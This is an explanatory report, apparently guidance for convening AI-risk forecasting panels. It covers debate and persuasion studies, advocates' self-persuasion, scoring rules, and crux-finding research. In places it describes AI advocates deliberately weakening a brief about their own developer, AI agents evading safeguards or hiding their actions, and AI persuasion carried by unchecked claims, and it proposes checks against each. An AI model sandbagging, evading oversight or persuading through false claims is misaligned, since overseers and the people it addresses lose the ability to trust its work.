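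When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of the judges who had started with the right answer still had it at the end. An AI advocate should therefore always have an opponent. Judges' Brier scores (lower is better) were also better after debate, at 0.231 compared with 0.335 with a single adviser. But the debate score was only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%.

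*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 507 people, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly better than chance. A single adviser did not help. Accuracy started low because about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

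Some judges also discussed the debate in small groups, which left their accuracy almost unchanged (63.0% before and 62.2% after). When the researchers instead combined judges' separate answers in a vote weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. This supports asking for private forecasts right after the argument. Results for AI judges varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but cut that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This evidence does not support replacing a panel's evaluators with an AI.

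In both studies, one side defended the truth and could point to facts that settled the question. No such facts exist yet about the damage AI agents will do by 2030, and advocates for all three risk models could cite real evidence. Elasky and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody knows whether language models are better than experts at judging long-range risk.

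The panel also needs its forecast to be a weighted average of the three risk models' estimates, which are 1%, 10% and 40%. A judge who picked a winner and adopted the winner's risk model would report only one of those figures.

AI advocates may also weaken their assigned case. Carro and colleagues worried that debaters trained to be truthful would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each to keep to a consistent position. A convener would need a similar rule, and someone who holds the evasion view should check that the AI's brief follows it.

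### When the better persuader wins

An AI advocate that does argue its case fully against human opponents may win because it is more persuasive, whatever the merits of the case. The June 2026 preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) compared AI systems with people including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader chatted with a member of the public about a British policy issue and tried to win them over to an assigned position. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

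Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters, letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved people 4.1 points further than the coached debaters did. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied in under a second.

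Much of the advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

Expert evaluators should be harder to sway, but perhaps not by much. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Human advocates on a panel would have days to write a brief, which would help them. In the experiment, the human participants arguing a side had to write every message during the chat and could not paste in prepared text. A panel's evaluators would also hear from the other side.

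These results support strict limits on length. A four-page brief can still hold many claims, so the convener could also cap their number. If each claim takes five minutes to check, 37 claims take about three hours and 12 take one hour. Someone should check the claims before the evaluators read the brief, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Checking won't show whether an accurate brief leaves out inconvenient facts.

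If one advocate uses a language model, the others should have the same one. But the model may not argue every side equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models were more persuasive when assigned the position they already favoured. A convener can ask the model for its own forecast several times before assigning it a role, and show the answers to the evaluators. In the same experiments, the second speaker had an advantage when debaters took turns, which is a reason to collect all the briefs at once.

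Evenly matched advocates may still overwhelm the people judging them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who tested several methods of supervising AI, including debate. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

The convener should also keep information about panel members away from the AI advocates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave the AI personal details about its opponents in some debates. With those details, the odds that people moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than in debates between two humans. Without them, the difference was not statistically significant. Withholding details is less effective for well-known experts, because a language model may have learned their opinions in training.

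### Arguing about the developer's own systems

Suppose a language model writes the brief claiming that its own developer's agents will evade safeguards. The developer has a commercial interest in a weak brief and controls how the model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt contests of persuasion by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. A developer could also do this unintentionally, by training a chatbot to give reassuring answers about itself.

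Nobody appears to have tested whether language models argue less well against their own developers. A convener could do so by having a model write 20 briefs about its developer's agents and 20 about a rival's, using the same evidence. Reviewers would rate the briefs with the company names removed. If the briefs about the developer's agents were consistently weaker, the convener should find another advocate.

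Using a rival company's language model replaces one conflict of interest with another, because the rival may gain if its competitor looks dangerous. AI companies also share an interest in how strictly governments regulate them. Running a downloadable language model on the panel's own computers would keep confidential drafts away from the developer and let outsiders repeat the work, but the model may still favour one side because of its training. The panel should record the version of whichever system it uses and the instructions it gives, and a named person with no ties to the developer should take responsibility for the brief.

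These precautions may not be enough for the evasion model. If that model is right, an AI system might also weaken a brief on the subject in ways its reviewers would miss. The evasion model is therefore the one a convener has most reason to assign to a person, although it may also be the hardest one to find a human advocate for.

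## Getting honest forecasts from people who argued assigned positions

A panelist assigned to argue that AI agents will evade safeguards must still give a private forecast once the role is over. Suppose she put the chance of a $1 billion loss at 10% before drawing her position and reports 40% afterwards, the figure her assigned model gives. She may still believe 10% but report 40% because a lower number would make her argument look insincere. Or she may have persuaded herself that 40% is right. The change may even be justified, since she has read more about evasion than anyone else on the panel.

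The convener can't tell from a forecast alone whether a member is misreporting, sincerely reporting a belief that the assigned role has distorted, or reporting a belief the role hasn't affected. Anonymity and rewards for accuracy can discourage misreporting, but they don't correct distorted beliefs. The evidence on how often roles distort beliefs comes from debating tournaments, forensic psychology and mock lawsuits, and none of it from AI risk panels.

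### Debaters who came to believe their side

Debating tournaments are a good place to study self-persuasion because the organisers decide at random which side each team argues. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested whether experienced debaters come to believe what they argue, surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and debated for an hour. They answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing, and after the debate but before hearing who had won.

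Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. In a debate on whether to regret free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the probability that the proposing side would win at least half of the other debates on the same topic, which measured their faith in the case rather than in their own skill. The researchers offered a cash prize for accuracy on both kinds of question, and a debater's chance of winning it was one minus the Brier score. Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose work favoured one side.

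| Gap between the two sides | Start of tournament | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | None | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the proposing side's case | Not asked | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Charity, on a nine-step scale | Not asked | 0.1 steps (not significant) | 0.2 steps |

Fifteen minutes of preparation were enough to open the gaps. The hour of debate did not reliably change them, but the study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction. The debaters did listen to each other. At the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. About 80% of the factual gap present after the debates remained the next day.

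The online tournaments also offered a prize of either €5 or €50 to test whether larger rewards would make debaters more careful. The factual gap was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but chance could explain that drop.

This is weaker evidence that debaters sincerely believed their answers than the tenfold increase suggests, because the Brier score hardly punishes small exaggerations. If a 7-point gap means that each debater moved 3.5 points, someone who knowingly exaggerated by that much would lose only about six cents on average, even with the €50 prize. The gap also lasted until the next day, and debaters were willing to report more arguments for the other side after the debate. Both findings are better evidence that their beliefs really changed.

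The factual gap was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of debating experience, compared with 10 among the rest, but the more experienced debaters' confidence in their side's case shifted just as much. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the shifts fairly well. The effect was more than three times the average in a debate about using private military companies against terrorism, and absent on some other topics.

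A panel resembles these tournaments in several ways, including random assignment and questions about probabilities. But its advocates have two days to prepare instead of 15 minutes, which could make self-persuasion stronger. Their knowledge of the subject and established opinions could make it weaker. The debaters also wanted to win, whereas panel members have to write something together. In Kish's *Polarized Speech* (2022), Schwardmann suggests that a more collaborative approach may help people avoid persuading themselves.

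The tournaments also do not show how far people would move on a risk they put at 1%, because the debaters' average answers were close to 50%. The average effect in earlier laboratory experiments was about five times as large, perhaps partly because journals are more likely to publish striking results. A convener should therefore expect shifts of at least a few points on questions with mid-range probabilities, and should not rule out larger shifts.

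### Experts who work for one side

The debaters knew they were arguing a side, but forensic psychologists who assess offenders are supposed to be impartial, whoever hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they are, using a deception on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists that Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes in detail.

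The experts received free training in two standard ways of scoring an offender's risk. Three weeks later they returned to score case files for $100 each. A retired lawyer talked to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he represented the prosecution and half that he represented the defence. They all then scored the same offenders.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence, on a checklist of psychopathic traits with a maximum score of 40. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs, which ordinary scoring errors would produce less than 3% of the time. The difference was smaller on the other instrument, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. This is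 another reason for a panel to define its questions precisely.

Only four experts guessed that the case was a pretence. When the researchers later sent participants their scores, the participants still tended to think that other people were the biased ones. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. A convener therefore can't learn much by asking former advocates whether the role affected them.

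These participants were experts who thought their scores would affect real cases, so they resemble a risk panel more than student debaters do in that respect. But nobody asked them to argue for anything, and they weren't rewarded for accuracy. The experiment is better evidence about the influence of panel members' employers than about the roles a convener assigns. A member employed by an AI developer or a campaign group may lean towards that organisation's view without knowing it, even while serving as an evaluator. The convener can at least pay everyone from the same fund and publish their affiliations.

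Arguing an assigned position may also change a member's reasons for a forecast without changing the forecast itself. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant was randomly assigned to work for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly (p = 0.060). But when participants listed the most important evidence, those working for the defence chose more items that undermined the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did (p = 0.047).

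Half of the participants had to compare three explanations of the allegation in a table, marking whether each piece of evidence fitted each explanation. The table made no significant difference to their ratings or their choice of evidence. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it might have missed a modest benefit. Still, a convener should not assume that a table comparing all the risk models will remove an advocate's bias.

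### Litigants who listed their own weaknesses

A simpler exercise worked much better in a mock lawsuit. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, divided 98 business students into pairs and randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages about the case and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and each was charged $5,000 in imaginary legal fees every five minutes.

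Before predicting the award, students in about half of the pairs read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and they listed some weaknesses in theirs.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The remaining gap of $4,676 was small enough to be due to chance. In earlier work, the same researchers told participants about the bias without asking them to list anything, which had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So a warning at the start of a panel is unlikely to be enough.

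Listing weaknesses may have helped less than it appeared to. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher, so students could have changed their predictions just by following that hint. Even if listing weaknesses did narrow the gap, a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate predictions.

A mock lawsuit resembles an AI panel in some ways, because in both, people with assigned roles read a common file and predict a number. The main difference is that each litigant gained from a favourable settlement, while an advocate has no financial stake in the evasion model. Stark and Milyavsky cite research showing that both lawyers and law students tend to become overconfident when representing a client, so legal training does not seem to prevent this overconfidence.

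The exercise takes a few minutes, so a panel might as well use it. Advocates already have to name the weakest point in their briefs, but because other people read the briefs, an advocate may pick a weakness that does little damage. It would be better for them to make a second, private list just before the final forecast.

### Paying for accuracy

Proper scoring rules discourage deliberate misreporting. Suppose the evasion advocate believes the probability is 10% and will receive a Brier score, where lower is better. If she reports 10%, she has a 10% chance of scoring 0.81 and a 90% chance of scoring 0.01, so her expected score is 0.09. If she exaggerates and reports 40%, the possible scores become 0.36 and 0.16, and her expected score doubles to 0.18.

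Someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term depends only on what she believes. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes.

Now suppose that arguing has moved her belief from 10% to 40%. She expects to score 0.24 if she reports 40% and 0.33 if she reports 10%, so the scoring rule gives her a reason to report the shifted belief. If the true probability is 10%, her expected score is 0.18 when she reports 40%, but would have been 0.09 had she reported 10%. She can discover the mistake only after the questions resolve, which is too late for the assessment.

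A reward deters even deliberate misreporting only if it is larger than what the member gains by misreporting. If a €50 prize depends on the Brier score as it did at the debating tournaments, a member who believes the probability is 10% loses €4.50 on average by reporting 40%, and about 13 cents by reporting 15%. An expert whose employer cares about the result may have far more at stake. Each member should also be able to win independently of the others, because a single prize for the best forecaster would encourage people to give extreme answers to stand out.

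### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

These rewards can be paid only after someone finds out what happened. A convener could pay fairly soon for forecasts about 2027, but few experts would change their answers for a payment in 2100. Nobody would be alive to collect after human extinction, so forecasters would earn the most by reporting a 0% chance of it, whatever they believe.

Reciprocal scoring, which the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. The organisers form two groups that cannot communicate and reward each member for coming close to the other group's median, so they can pay within days. Members who expect the other group to study the evidence carefully and answer honestly can best predict its median by studying the evidence carefully themselves.

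The method can also reward conformity. Suppose an engineer has seen unpublished records of agents hiding their actions and believes the risk is 30%. She expects the other group, which has not seen the records, to have a median of 8%. If she is right about the median and the organisers use squared error, her penalty is 0.048 for reporting 30% and zero for reporting 8%. She would therefore score better by ignoring the evidence the panel most needs to hear. Members of both groups could also score well by copying a well-known published estimate that none of them had examined.

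The second group is also hard to choose. If its members have not read the advocates' briefs, the panel scores better by ignoring what it learned from those briefs. If they have read them, one persuasive advocate may have misled both groups, and each would be rewarded for sharing the other's mistake.

A convener could avoid some of this by asking each member for two numbers: the member's own probability, with no reward attached, and a prediction of the second group's median, with a reward for accuracy. If the engineer answered 30% and 8%, the convener would know that she thought the others were missing something and could ask her what it was. Her own forecast would still depend on her honesty, but the reward would give her no reason to change it.

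### Private forecasts before and after

Without a forecast from before the draw, nobody could tell whether an advocate's view had changed or had been the same all along. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* describes the same difficulty in studies of real court cases. Those studies show that experts favour the side that hired them, but cannot establish why.

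Members should ideally read the common file of evidence before making this forecast. Otherwise, the change between their two forecasts will combine what they learned from the file with the effect of the role. Reading first may also reduce the bias. In a 1995 experiment by Babcock's group, mock litigants who learned their role before reading the case disagreed much more than those who learned it afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues report that a 2019 replication found about half the original effect, which was still sizeable. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, and people have less reason to read selectively before they have a side. The convener should therefore send the file a few days before drawing lots.

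Advocates make their second forecast after they are released from their roles. A change from the first forecast does not by itself prove bias. If the evasion advocate has moved from 10% to 20% and the evaluators from 10% to 18%, most of her change probably reflects evidence that everyone found convincing. If the evaluators have stayed at 10%, her role is a more likely explanation, though she may have learned something she failed to convey to them.

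One panel is too small to measure the effect reliably. Suppose individual changes in forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to roles. With three advocates on each side, the standard error of the difference between the sides is about 8 points, so a gap of 7 points could easily arise by chance. Detecting such a gap 80% of the time would take about 32 advocates on each side. Organisers who run many panels should keep the forecasts and analyse them together.

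Anonymity may help members who are afraid of seeming disloyal to the position they were assigned. People in Asch's conformity experiment followed the majority much less often in a version where they wrote their answers privately instead of saying them aloud. But that experiment studied pressure from a majority, and nobody appears to have tested whether anonymity changes what former advocates report.

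Anonymity is also difficult to achieve on a small panel. The convener has to match each member's two forecasts and know whether they came from an advocate, and if each model has only one advocate, the role identifies the person. Someone outside the panel could hold the list of names and give the convener only the combined forecast changes for the advocates and for the evaluators.

### When opposite shifts cancel

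If equal numbers of people argue for each side, their biases may cancel out in the average forecast. For example, if two members argue that a risk is high, two argue that it is low, and each member's forecast moves five points towards the side they argued, the average doesn't change.

| Member | Argued that the risk is | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 15% | 20% |
| B | High | 25% | 30% |
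| C | Low | 15% | 10% |
| D | Low | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | | 20% | 20% |
| Highest minus lowest | | 10 points | 20 points |

The mean is unchanged, but the members now appear to disagree twice as much. If the panel published the range from 10% to 30% as a measure of expert disagreement, half its width would come from the roles the convener assigned. A policymaker might then delay a decision because the experts seemed too divided.

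The debating tournaments offer some evidence that assigning equal numbers of people to opposing sides keeps their overall average close to that of people with no side. At the online events, the two sides' average answers on the factual questions were 51.5% and 60.5%, with a midpoint of 56%. The adjudicators, who had no side, averaged 54.6%, a difference of 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues describe the two sides' shifts as equal, although by these averages one side was 3.1 points from the adjudicators and the other 5.9.

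Balance is harder to achieve with several risk models. Suppose the models that give 1%, 10% and 40% each have one advocate. All three advocates start with a private forecast of 10%, and each moves a fifth of the way towards their assigned model. They end at 8.2%, 10% and 16%, which raises the mean to 11.4%. The shifts do not cancel because 40% is much further from 10% than 1% is. They would cancel only if the advocates' first forecasts averaged 17%, the average of the three models with equal weights. Self-persuasion would pull the panel's mean towards this equal-weight average even if nobody thought the models equally likely. Splitting the evasion model, which gives 40%, between two advocates would raise the mean further.

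### Leaving advocates out of the final forecast

The convener can avoid both misreporting and self-persuasion by advocates by taking the final forecast only from evaluators. The adjudicators at the online tournaments answered the same questions as the debaters and did better, with a 69.3% chance of winning the prize compared with about 65.5%. The adjudicators were not chosen at random, and their greater experience may explain some of their advantage. Answering 50% every time would have given either group a 75% chance, so neither knew much about the facts in question.

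Excluding the advocates also discards what they know. Suppose each member's forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors are independent. The standard error is then 4.1 points for the average of six forecasts and 5.8 points for the average of three. On these assumptions, a panel gains accuracy by dropping its three advocates only if their roles bias the six-person average by more than 4.1 points. If all three advocates' forecasts had moved 3.5 points in the same direction, they would bias that average by only 1.75 points.

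Experts read many of the same papers, so their errors are not independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the bias would need to exceed only 2.9 points. Advocates might also move much further than the debaters did.

Accuracy alone therefore does not determine whose forecasts to count, but an average of the evaluators' forecasts is easier to defend, because no reader can object that half of the forecasters had just argued for positions the convener gave them. The convener should decide which forecasts will count before seeing any of them, and publish the average with and without the advocates. Readers need to know if including the advocates changes the average by ten points, though a one-point difference would hardly matter.

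## Finding the questions on which the disagreement turns

After the advocates step out of their roles and everyone gives a second private forecast, the panel may still disagree as widely as before. It can then look for cruxes, the questions whose answers are expected to change someone's forecast. The best evidence on how such a search goes comes from two Forecasting Research Institute projects, a tournament in 2022 and an adversarial collaboration in 2023. Participants in both argued their own views, so neither tested assigned advocacy.

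### A tournament that moved almost nobody

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in particular risks. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

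The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

Some readers blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction and could hardly absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions. Others complained that people had stopped engaging with their teams, or that nobody seemed to know much about machine learning. If these critics were right, a smaller group that spent longer on AI alone should have come closer to agreement.

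### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the follow-up, which took place in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), came out in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

Eleven of the project's 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The search for this concerned group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

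Every participant forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. Participants debated on a private forum and met a member of the other group by video every two weeks. In these calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

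| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Eleven of the 22 participants moved towards the other group, mostly by a little and often for reasons unrelated to the debate. Six participants in the concerned group lowered their forecasts. Three cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had decided that AI might take over without killing everyone, and a fifth had found that the arrival of humans was less deadly for related species than expected. The sixth gave no reason. The group's median fell from 25% to 20% entirely because of one person, who held the middle forecast both times and cited the public reaction.

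Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One of the increases shows what a good conversation can do. During a call, a sceptic estimated that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upwards. He then realised that a forecast he expected to raise must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten. (It was still only 0.00001%.)

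The groups seem to have understood each other fairly well. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that killing every human would be hard, and that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intended. But Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves rather than asking participants whether the other side had understood them, which would have been a stricter test.

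A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned group's case, they left out its first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. These two starting points can lead to very different probabilities. To use invented numbers, if extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of extinction is about 67%. Someone who misses this difference can repeat every other argument correctly and still not understand why the concerned group's estimate is 20%.

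### What an answer is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. They also set four questions, some repeated from the 33, for about an hour's work each. To compare the questions, they needed to measure how much someone would learn from each answer. An event that would greatly change a forecast makes a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen.

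Their measure, called value of information, builds on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose someone moves from a forecast of *q* to a forecast of *p*, and *p* is right. The expected improvement in their log score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

Now let *r* be a person's current forecast of the main risk and *c* the probability they give to the crux event. If the event happens, their forecast becomes *y*, and if it doesn't, it becomes *n*. Then:

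Value of information = *c* × KL(*y*, *r*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*n*, *r*)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose forecast of existential catastrophe is 25%. She thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The calculation below uses base-10 logarithms.

| | Chance | New forecast | Divergence from 25% | Chance × divergence |
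|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.0536 | 0.0107 |
| It does not happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.0127 |

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would occur would be worth 0.244 to her on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. Most of the crux's value comes from its less likely outcome. She will probably learn in 2030 that the event did not happen and raise her forecast by less than five points.

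A typical concerned participant could find no better question than this. The median participant's own best question was 5.3% as valuable as an oracle in the concerned group and 9.5% as valuable among the sceptics, although the sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove. For a sceptic at 1%, a question worth about 9.5% of an oracle would move the forecast to either 3.37% or 0.41%, depending on the answer.

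Questions that suited a whole group were worth less. For the sceptics, the most valuable was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue its makers' goals, would say they had halved their estimates. These questions were worth 1.2% and 2.4% as much as an oracle. Both are about whether people like the forecasters will change their minds, so they show whom each group trusts but not what evidence would persuade those people. A panel that found such a crux should ask what the trusted people would need to see.

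The groups' top five questions had nothing else in common. The sceptics cared about technologies able to kill everyone and about AI systems caught seeking power, while the concerned group cared mostly about alignment. Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. One asked whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, and another whether the US government would require tests before companies deployed AI systems. A convener who chose indicators by how often people discuss them could easily have picked both.

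The exact rankings deserve little weight. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 11 participants in each group, only a few questions stayed near the top.

### Questions that bring people together or push them apart

A question can be informative to two people and leave them as far apart as before. The second measure, value of discrimination, is the amount by which an answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement. To measure the disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b*, Rosenberg and colleagues add the divergences in both directions:

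*D* = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

Value of discrimination = *D* now − [*c* × *D* if the event happens + (1 − *c*) × *D* if it does not]

The two people may disagree about *c*, the chance of the event, so the formula combines their estimates by multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result to a probability. If the formula gives a positive value, the question is a convergent crux, and the answer should bring the two closer. If the value is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and the answer should move them further apart.

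The best convergent crux was whether METR, or a group with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for a typical pair, whom they call Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (a concerned participant).

| | Now | METR finds the abilities | It does not |
|---|---|---|---|
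| Blake's forecast | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's forecast | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |
| *D* | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Blake gives the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, so the compromise is about 22%. The expected disagreement is then 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% below its current level. Reducing the 22.7-point gap by 5.35% gives the published figure of 21.48 points. Weighting the two future gaps directly gives about 21.7 points.

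If METR finds the abilities, both become more worried and the gap between them widens. The gap narrows only if METR doesn't find them, almost entirely because Yael becomes less worried.

Yael does not expect even this small convergence. By her probabilities, the average future gap is 22.7 points (31.5% of 30.3 plus 68.5% of 19.2), the same as today. Blake expects the gap to shrink to 20.9 points because he thinks the discovery is less likely. The expected narrowing, measured in points, therefore comes from their disagreement about what METR will find. A convener looking for convergent cruxes should start with near-term events to which the two sides give very different probabilities.

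The METR question, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The answer would not change the gap between many other pairs, and it would widen the gap for a few. Some concerned participants said that the discovery of dangerous abilities would reassure them slightly, since it would mean that testers were able to catch such abilities in time.

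The strongest divergent crux due by 2030 was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. In the typical pair, a concerned participant called Riley puts existential catastrophe at 30% and gives the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, puts catastrophe at 0.0000001%, gives the researchers a 1% chance of halving their estimates, and would not change her forecast either way. Most likely, the researchers won't halve their estimates and Riley will become more worried, so the expected disagreement on this measure increases by about 10%.

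Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. One longer-range question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no net effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. A panel that recorded only the probability of fast growth would miss this dispute.

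### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups looked much more alike when the organisers asked about more kinds of harm over a longer period. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median chance that AI causes at least one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
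| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each row is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Widening the set of harms removes much of the disagreement. The concerned group's final median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics', but its median for the wider set of harms before 2100 was less than five times theirs. Extending the period removes most of the remaining disagreement. Sceptics expected dangerous AI to arrive much later, partly because they thought robots would develop slowly and businesses would take a long time to adopt new systems. Both groups thought AI able to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the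 sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

The agreement is therefore partly like that of the two panel members who both reported 9% after multiplying opposite probabilities. People with similar totals disagree about when the harm would come and what it would be. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead. Still, the result helps a panel because it shows that someone who puts extinction at 0.1% may be far from complacent. Several sceptics said their own forecasts were worryingly high. If an assessment covers only extinction by 2100, its experts could seem more divided than they are over whether AI needs watching.

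Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct. Readers of the summary questioned whether this amounts to a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on other subjects. Another thought that anyone predicting a break with the past has to offer a theory, because the evidence cannot come from history. Asking both groups about an unrelated controversy would help to settle the question.

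### What has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so a panel can't use the result to decide which group's forecasts for 2100 to believe.

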